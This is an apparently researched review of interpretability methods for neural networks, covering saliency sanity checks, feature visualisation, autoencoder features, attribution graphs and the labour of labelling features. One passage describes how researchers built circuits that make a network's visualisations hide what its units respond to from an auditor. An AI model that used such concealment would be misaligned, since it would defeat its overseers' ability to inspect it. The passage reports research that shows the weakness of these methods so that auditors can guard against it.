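A useful heatmap should change a great deal during the first test, because by the end the network can no longer classify anything. In a second test, a new network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong answers. On new images, it did no better than guessing, so its heatmaps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

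Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed the first test, as its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a neural network. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were random, because both methods multiply by the input image. A viewer judging by eye could easily accept such a heatmap from a network with randomised layers.

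Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test's result depends on the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network and a random one might produce similar heatmaps even with a perfect method. They therefore designed tasks with a known answer. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with an untrained one, so it passed on this task, as did the plain gradient. The evidence is mainly example maps, but one clear success is enough to refute the idea that guided backpropagation never depends on the model.

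*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared the randomization test with another way of judging heatmaps. The researchers replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy, starting with the most strongly highlighted parts, and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better by this measure than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the earlier ranking.

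Binder and colleagues gave two reasons why the randomisation test can mislead. First, the test favours heatmaps that change, and noise changes reliably. The usual similarity score depends on how two images vary together, so two unrelated patches of static score close to zero, and a method that ignored the network and drew fresh static each time would pass easily. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the network use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also randomised a single layer in a network with connections that skip layers, and its scores for the 1,000 classes often stayed close to their original values.

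As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, the covering test has its own weakness, because a photograph with blurred patches is unlike anything in the network's training data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) offers some support for the original conclusion. In its experiments on images, all the methods that pass gradients back through the network unmodified responded to randomisation.

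None of these critics disputes that a heatmap should depend on the model. If the heatmap for one image looks the same after every weight is randomised, it cannot show what training taught the network about that image, even if the method works well on other images. Passing the test establishes much less, but people still treat it as proof. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and concludes from this that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a heatmap of random noise would also produce low similarity.

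### Synthetic images that someone can fake

A synthetic image is the solution to an optimisation problem:

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

a(x) is the activation of the unit under study, and R(x) is a penalty for images that look like static, with λ setting its weight. The software starts its search from random noise. Nothing in the formula requires x* to resemble an image the network would ever meet.

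In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used the difference between synthetic images and real photographs to build networks whose visualisations misrepresent what their units respond to. Their first method wires six units into a small circuit. Say the original network has one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. A small classifier checks whether the input is a real photograph or a synthetic image, which is easy because the visualisation software starts from noise. For photographs, the classifier lets the feather unit's activation through to the output and blocks the donut unit's. For synthetic images, it does the opposite. The final unit therefore responds to feathers in every real photograph, but visualising it produces a donut.

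The classifier was right on 99.49% of images it had not trained on. When Geirhos and colleagues attached such circuits to the whole last layer of an image network, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

Their other method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that stay inactive below the level synthetic images reach. With these added to one layer of another network, all 512 units in the layer had nearly identical synthetic images, but the network's accuracy did not change.

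Both tricks require someone to tamper with the network. Geirhos and colleagues mention a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from an auditor, but they consider such cases rarely plausible and built the circuits mainly to show what is possible. Their test on ordinary networks matters more in practice. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, because both show paws and whiskers, and a good synthetic image of a cat should activate those units too. They found that synthetic images instead take largely different paths through the network. They also proved that nobody can guarantee the reliability of such images without already knowing a lot about the network.

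The finding on ordinary networks makes synthetic images weaker evidence, but it doesn't prove any particular image wrong. An image optimised to raise one unit's activation could still contain whatever excites that unit, even if the rest of the network processes the image in an unusual way. But viewers usually want to know how the network handles photographs, and they cannot learn that from the synthetic image alone.

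An obvious check is to show real photographs beside the synthetic image, as *Feature Visualization* did with its baseball and stripes examples. This would expose the circuit above, since the photographs would show feathers and the synthetic image a donut. A mismatch gives the viewer a reason to investigate before naming the unit, though it doesn't show which is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the photographs represent the inputs the network will receive.

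### Activating examples from one slice of text

Real examples have problems too, the simplest being that a reader sees only a small share of them. The Neuronpedia page described earlier draws on about 3.1 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a thousand would be active about 3,100 times in that sample, so the 20 strongest examples would cover 0.6% of its activity. A reader who names the feature after those 20 is guessing that the name fits the rest.

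*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a more surprising failure in BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers picked a neuron and looked for a pattern in the sentences that activated it most. In one collection of text, these sentences suggested that neuron 221 had to do with the meanings of song titles. When the researchers ran 58,645 Wikipedia sentences through the same model, the ones that activated the neuron most had nothing to do with song titles. For many neurons, each collection produced a different clear pattern.

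"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the false impression that a neuron encodes one simple concept partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. A neuron's activation measures how far a sentence lies in a certain direction, and which sentences lie furthest depends on the collection. The northernmost towns in Italy are mostly Alpine and German-speaking, while the northernmost towns in France are flat and close to Belgium. Each list has an obvious theme, but neither theme is what "north" means. In the same way, the top sentences for a neuron may resemble each other because they come from the same part of the data.

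The researchers recommend using several datasets. If a neuron's name still fits when the text changes from Wikipedia to court records to chat logs, the name is less likely to reflect only one dataset. The same advice applies to sparse autoencoder features and to attribution graphs, because readers of those graphs rely on dataset examples to name the parts.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

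If top examples can show a clear theme that the model never learned, a network with no training at all might yield convincing features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and prepared several versions of each:

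- the trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- the same, except that the model kept its trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token on input)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable identity

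They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, generally using 100 million tokens of text and allowing 32 active features per token, and drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model with 70 billion parameters read each feature's activating examples and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to judge whether markers in new snippets were on the tokens that activated the feature. This is easier with a better explanation, and if the explanation is useless, the model can only guess.

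In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained model's. In the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy also did not clearly distinguish trained models from random ones.

In one fully randomised model, a feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In a model that had not begun training, another was active on "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches, training simulators or running shoes. Both features are easy to explain, and both respond to a piece of text regardless of its meaning. Even in a random network, each token enters as its own fixed list of numbers, and random layers can pass on information about which token it was. The control removes these fixed lists, which is consistent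 with its poor scores. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve structure already present in language or add some of their own, and they leave open which matters more.

They also found a measure that does separate the models. For each feature, they worked out what share p_t of its activation fell on each token t and computed the entropy,

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

which is zero if a feature responds to one token and grows as the activation spreads over more. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there stand for ideas that people can put in many different words. In random models it stayed lower and did not rise. Only the trained models had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain. High entropy alone would not be enough, since the control had plenty of it and its features made no sense.

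The result is narrower than the title suggests. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models, used one main collection of text and relied on one model to write explanations. They claim only that a high average score fails to show that autoencoders learned something from trained models, not that they learned nothing. They also mention contrary results. An earlier study of single-layer transformers found that scores of this kind did distinguish trained from random networks, and another found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In Pythia too, the random versions of the smallest model scored fairly low, but the gap narrowed in larger models, which is awkward because those are the ones people most want to inspect.

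Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They began with artificial data so that they knew which features an autoencoder should find. They mixed 3,200 invented features, about 20 at a time, into lists of 100 numbers, making some features far more common than others. Four designs of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones, which is a problem for anyone using an autoencoder to look for rare faults.

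They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b whose feature directions started out random and had to stay close to where they began. These features averaged 0.87 accuracy on an explanation test, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than it seems, because the constraint still allowed a fair amount of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). It could therefore still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

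Stricter versions did worse. In one comparison, an ordinary autoencoder reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations, the near-random version 79%, and a version with completely fixed random directions 58%. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the part that decides which texts activate each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on the explanation test. Training clearly has an effect, but the scores people usually report don't show how large it is. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of those scores rather than a judgment of autoencoders.

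### Checks a viewer can ask for

A random baseline takes the least work of these checks. Researchers who publish a heatmap can show one from a randomised copy of the network beside it, and those who publish a page of features can include a page from an untrained model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each of their autoencoders, so computing time is a poor reason to omit the baseline for a model of that size. The baseline should appear next to each kind of score, because a method can beat it on one and tie on another.

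An intervention, such as steering a feature or pasting a baseball onto an image of a grey whale, tests whether what a visualization shows affects the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether editing a language model's features could change one fact and leave others alone. They replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

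Interventions need a baseline as well. Ordinary autoencoders scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on this test at the higher numbers of active features, and versions with completely fixed random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. In both cases, software had learned which features to swap, and with 73,728 to choose from, it could find useful combinations even among random directions. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen combination of features can change the answer, but not that each feature stands for the concept on its label.

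Held-out examples are texts or images that played no part in naming the feature. They should include weak activations and cases where the feature is inactive, and ideally come from a different collection. Korznikov and colleagues tested each explanation on 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. An even split simplifies scoring but can make a label look more useful than it is. Suppose a label is right 90% of the time on both groups, and the feature is active in one text out of every hundred. Among 10,000 ordinary texts, the label would correctly match 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly match 990 of the other 9,900, so only about one match in twelve would be correct. A viewer therefore needs to know how often the feature is active in ordinary text, as well as how well its label scored.

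## How much of a language model's computation can an attribution graph show?

A page of activating examples may suggest what a feature stands for, but it doesn't show what the model does with that feature. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw the whole route from a prompt to the next token. Most of its nodes are features, and its arrows show their estimated effects. The graph relies on the labels of dozens of features at once, so every labelling problem described so far also applies to it.

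The best-known version comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Building the graph

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Because most MLP neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a substitute for the MLPs.

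The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe a step of computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths there are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

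where JumpReLU sets any score below a feature's threshold to zero. The substitute for the MLP's output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all layers so far:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ'≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

Training brings the transcoder's output, ŷ, close to the real output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error is about 22%.

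When the substitute replaced every MLP, the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out both the easy cases and the original's mistakes.

A substitute that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. The method therefore corrects the substitute separately for each prompt:

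1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Freeze attention, which means reusing the recorded pattern of which token draws on which as a set of fixed numbers. Do the same with the factors that rescale the residual stream.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the substitute's.
4. Compute the direct effect of each token, active feature and error term on every later feature and on the output.

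After step 3, the corrected substitute reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, because the error terms make up any difference. A much worse substitute would also match exactly, but with larger error terms.

Freezing makes step 4 simple, because only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between one feature and the next. The arrow from a source feature s to a target t is

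A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's strength and w is a weight that holds for this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its score before the threshold. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, because the method has no account of where they come from.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might represent Texas as an intermediate step. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph and read the examples that activate its features. They then grouped related features by hand into supernodes with names such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". A "say" feature raises the probability of particular next words.

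One route through the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and joins the first at "say Austin". "Texas" and "say a capital" also have arrows directly to the output. Other arrows run from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

How features are grouped depends on the prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers group them into one supernode. Similarly, one of the "Texas" features is active on text about Texan law and government, but that context is irrelevant to finding the capital. The researchers tried automatic clustering and found no method that produced all the groups they needed.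 Others have since automated the grouping, for example in *ADAG* (2026) and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that are not US states required a stronger intervention.

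The swap is good evidence that Haiku uses a representation of Texas on this prompt, because replacing "Texas" would not have had this effect if the model relied only on the shortcut. The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes.

Some of the other test results are less informative than they look. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, so researchers who change one have to choose a layer at which to stop applying the change. They hold everything up to that layer at its altered value, so earlier features respond exactly as the graph predicts, whatever the model would have done. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues also tried several stopping layers and typically used the one with the largest effect. They kept attention frozen during the tests, so a change that works by redirecting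 attention would not show up in either the graph or its test.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software has to discard most of them. It first takes the absolute value of each arrow and divides it by the total entering the same node. If A is the table of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. Suppose "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output, and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin" plus another 10% of the output's input directly. The influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default, and then prunes the arrows between them more gently.

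Ameisen and colleagues published the graph for another acronym prompt at four settings. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from the tokens and features shown, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader who prefers the 27-node graph to the 236-node one gives up about a third of the completeness for it.

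The same threshold can leave very different numbers of nodes in different set-ups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) drew graphs for Gemma-2-2b. A threshold of 70% left about 585 features, over 20 times as many as in the acronym example. A threshold of 40% left between 40 and 80, and their version of the Dallas graph had 42. They used the two thresholds on different collections of prompts, which may explain some of the difference. A 42-feature graph looks as complete as a 585-feature one, although the features it leaves out account for more than half of the influence.

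Patel and colleagues also used a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to make graphs larger. Ameisen and colleagues compared this design with a cross-layer transcoder on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features of the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer in the per-layer graph. If the same reinforcement happens in the original model, the merged graph misrepresents that model.

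Pruning can also remove the step a reader is looking for. Patel and colleagues built 100 two-step questions about capitals, and pruning left at least one of the graphs with no feature for the intermediate state or country. Someone who saw only that graph might conclude that the model had taken a shortcut.

The diagrams in the Anthropic papers leave out still more. When the prompt is a sum, for example, many features represent only that it is about mathematics. The model needs these features, but the researchers omit them because they don't explain how it gets the answer. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, so the completeness scores above apply to the pruned graph, not to the few labelled boxes that most readers see.

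### What the method leaves out

The most serious omission is how the model forms its attention patterns, which the graph freezes and treats as given. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but that is almost useless without showing how the model found that word. The model probably attended to the word that followed "Aunt" the last time it appeared.

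A multiple-choice question shows the same problem more clearly. Haiku answers "B" when asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph leads back to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but not to anything that explains how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". Extending the method to explain attention is hard because attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens. With 100 active features per token, each pair of tokens has 10,000 combinations to consider. Researchers are working on this extension, and *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, cites a paper on tracing attention through interactions between features.

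Error terms also limit what a graph can show. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traces back to tokens in the prompt, and the rest starts at error terms that nobody can interpret. With a per-layer transcoder, the figure for the same prompt was 37%. Error terms can dominate when a prompt is unusual. When Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This makes the graphs less useful for studying attacks, because attackers often write unusual prompts.

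An attribution graph shows only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because other features have suppressed it. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan won't show the suppressed features unless the researcher already knows to add them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

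Each graph also covers a single prompt. It is hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on another prompt, because features can be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. Larger transcoders tended to split the concept even further.

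The fixed weights between features could in principle provide a general wiring diagram, but many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect on what the model does. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes much of this clutter, but it handles suppression badly, since a feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active alongside it. For two-digit addition, the researchers restricted the diagram to features active on such sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. They could also check every feature against all 10,000 possible sums, which exposed errors in their labels. For example, from text examples alone, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

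Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this is difficult to quantify, and the estimate depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. Their published examples come from the successes, and they believe that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How well the arrows predict a change

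Experiments on Haiku's addition circuit give an idea of how far to trust the arrows in an attribution graph. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one group of routes estimating the size of the sum and a separate route computing its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

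Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence shown in the graph with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the model, across many pairs of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. They also made identical changes to the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the results pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies then grew with each layer, and were much larger in the size of an effect than in its direction. An arrow between nearby layers is therefore more reliable than a long chain of arrows.

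An attribution graph's prediction can fail when a change to one feature alters which features are active later. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in TopK autoencoders, which give every feature a score, keep the k highest positive scores as feature strengths, and set the rest to zero. For example, if k is 2 and four features score 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, the first two are active. If removing a feature in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's strength then drops from 3.0 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts only that the second feature's strength drops by 0.2.

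Li used pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. On five public TopK pairs, removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection made up most of the total change. Weakening a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, applies the predicted changes to all the scores, including those of inactive features, and selects again:

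standard graph: ẑ = z + P Δp

margin graph: ẑ = TopK(p + Δp)

Here p is the list of scores, z the list of strengths, and Δp the predicted change in the scores. P discards the changes to features that were inactive at the start. Li divides the size of the prediction's error by the size of the true change, so 0 means a perfect prediction and 1 means one no better than predicting no change. In the four-feature example, the standard graph's error is 0.97. On a pair from Pythia-70M, its median error was 0.739, and selecting again reduced it to 0.121.

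The margin graph predicted features better than the standard graph but predicted the model's behavior less accurately. Li inserted each graph's predicted feature strengths into Pythia-70M and measured how the model's preference for the correct verb form changed, as in "the keys are" over "the keys is". Over 4,893 interventions, the margin graph's average error was 0.285 logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens), compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which was also lower than the margin graph's.

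This happens because swapping features changes the autoencoder's output a lot even when the model's own activations hardly change. In the model, the autoencoder's error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old error in place. So some of the switching on and off seems to come from the selection rule rather than from the model. Attribution graphs also hold their error terms fixed, so the result is relevant to them, though the effect may differ in size.

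The result is hard to generalize because it comes from a single-author preprint about models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and its test of the output used one task and one pair of autoencoders. The error also depends heavily on the autoencoder design. On a public pair with a ReLU rule, which keeps every positive score, the standard graph's median error was only 0.075. Anthropic's transcoders use JumpReLU, which keeps or drops each feature independently of the others, but a feature's strength still jumps when its score crosses the threshold. Li explains how to extend the margin graph to that rule, but the pairs in the main comparison all use TopK or ReLU.

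The simpler way to find the effect of a single change is to make it and run the model. In Li's test on a data-centre GPU, rerunning the relevant layer for 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds, while predicting their effects with the margin graph took 10.3. Prediction is useful when an analyst wants to survey possible effects before choosing what to test.

The choice of autoencoder also affects the graph. Li trained several from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one autoencoder's graph from another's by combining features. Using all of the other autoencoder's features recovered 85% of the graph, measured by the squared size of its entries, but using only the active ones recovered 47%. Most of the missing part was on features slightly below the cutoff for being active. Two analysts with equally good autoencoders could therefore see noticeably different graphs of the same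 model on the same prompt.

### Circuits made of neurons

Many of these problems come from the substitute, which may not be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits directly through a model's neurons. This avoids both reconstruction error and the need to train a transcoder, which takes roughly 210 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter version, according to Ameisen and colleagues.

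The usual objection to neuron circuits is that they would be too large and too muddled to read. Ameisen and colleagues tested a baseline that kept only neurons above a certain activation, and found that transcoders did better on every measure. Arora and colleagues point out that this baseline selected neurons by activation, whereas they rank neurons by estimated effect. They add that Ameisen and colleagues did not report results for simply replacing the transcoder's features with neurons in the same tracing method. Arora and colleagues also record each neuron before the MLP mixes the neurons together, while earlier comparisons often used the mixed output.

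They tested circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". The score for a circuit C is

F(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb and M is the complete model. To compute m(C), they fix everything outside the circuit at its average activation, and for m(∅) they fix everything. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. About 200 neurons came close to 1, roughly as few as with sparse autoencoder features. Fixing those neurons and leaving the rest of the model free nearly abolished the preference, as it should if the circuit is complete.

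The graph needed far more arrows than neurons. For a choice between two forms of a verb, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and kept about 100,000 arrows, a tenth of the candidates, to reach a score above 0.8.

They also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of the same model. The software found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, and changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") in most of 50 similar questions.

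Two models, analyzed in different ways, both appear to use Texas as an intermediate step, which is encouraging. But the match between the groups is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect. Some of the labels also fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un".

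Neuron circuits keep some of the restrictions of the Anthropic method. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention when they compute effects, and they treat the model's other non-linear steps as linear for the given prompt, although they measure the final scores on the unmodified model. Using neurons doesn't make the graph easier to read either. The first limitation they list is that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For example, they left 234 neurons out of the Dallas diagram.

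## How much can a person inspect, and how consistently?

The estimate of 7,100 hours to read every feature of Gemma-2-2b was based on a guess of one minute per feature. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three experts on similar work. DECODE is a visual analytics system for checking sparse autoencoder features and the explanations language models write for them. The experts used it on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, a larger model in the same family.

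DECODE has 20 activating examples for each feature. Kim and colleagues divided a feature's examples into four bands by activation strength and drew five from each, so the expert sees weak activations as well as strong ones. Three language models each wrote an explanation of the feature, and each explanation has three automatic scores, so each feature has nine scores.

The software also measures how far the three explanations agree. It splits them into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes

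S = (1/3) Σ_k [(m_k − 1) / 2] W_k

Here m_k is the number of models with a phrase in group k, and W_k is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each model has a weight of 1, split equally among its phrases. If each model writes one phrase and all three match, S is 1. If only two match, S is 1/3. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, since the three models may share a bias.

### Three stages and five categories

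An expert assigns every feature to one of five categories by answering up to three questions:

1. Do two similar features divide one concept arbitrarily? The expert compares pairs of features that point in similar directions. One pair consisted of a feature active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another active only on "state". Each looked fine alone, but the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". The category for such pairs is Incoherent Splitting.
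2. Do the explanations match the examples? If they do, the feature is Well-Explained.
3. If they don't match, what went wrong? Missed Syntax means that the explanations overlooked a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending. Missed Context means that they overlooked a shared topic or tone. Noisy Activation means that the examples have no coherent pattern to explain.

Better explanations would fix problems in the Missed Syntax and Missed Context categories, but Incoherent Splitting and Noisy Activation are faults in the autoencoder and need a different repair.

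Experts label only a small share of the features by hand. Their labels train a classifier, which predicts the category of each remaining feature from summary numbers such as its scores and activation statistics. DECODE first recommends typical cases for the expert to label, then cases near the boundary between two categories. Finally, it recommends cases where the classifier is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. Once the predictions stabilize, the expert applies them to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues call the results propagated labels.

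### Time per feature and per graph

The three experts, whom Kim and colleagues call P1, P2 and P3, had one to three years' experience in interpretability research. Each had a 30-minute tutorial, then worked through all three stages alone. In the lower rows of the table, the first number is how many features the expert put in a category by hand, and the second is the total after propagation.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
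|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of labelling | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Labels set by hand | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Incoherent Splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-Explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed Context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy Activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

The experts took between 0.67 and 0.92 minutes per label, so the guess of one minute was slightly high. At their pace, labelling all 16,384 features once would take roughly 180 to 250 hours. Labelling an autoencoder with 262,144 features would take 2,900 to 4,000 hours. Labelling the 30 million features of Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would take 335,000 to 460,000 hours, or about 170 to 230 years of full-time work.

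A complete diagnosis takes longer than one label, because many labels in the first two stages only send a feature on to the next stage. The experts spent 1.2 to 1.4 minutes for each feature they placed in a final category by hand. At that pace, the whole set would take 340 to 390 hours. Ordinary features might go faster, however, because the software was designed to recommend many ambiguous ones. Labeling slowed as the questions became harder. A label took 28 to 50 seconds in the first stage and 50 to 65 seconds in the third, which all three experts found the most difficult.

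Attribution graphs take far longer, with Patel and colleagues estimating one to two researcher-hours to annotate one fully. In the 15 human-annotated graphs they used for comparison, people had sorted an average of 34 features into six or seven groups. Graphs pruned at the threshold used in that comparison have about 585 features, so the annotations cover perhaps 6% of them. Only about a quarter of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts gave satisfying insight. If researchers had to annotate every graph fully before knowing whether it was useful, each satisfying graph would take four to eight hours.

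### How good were the labels?

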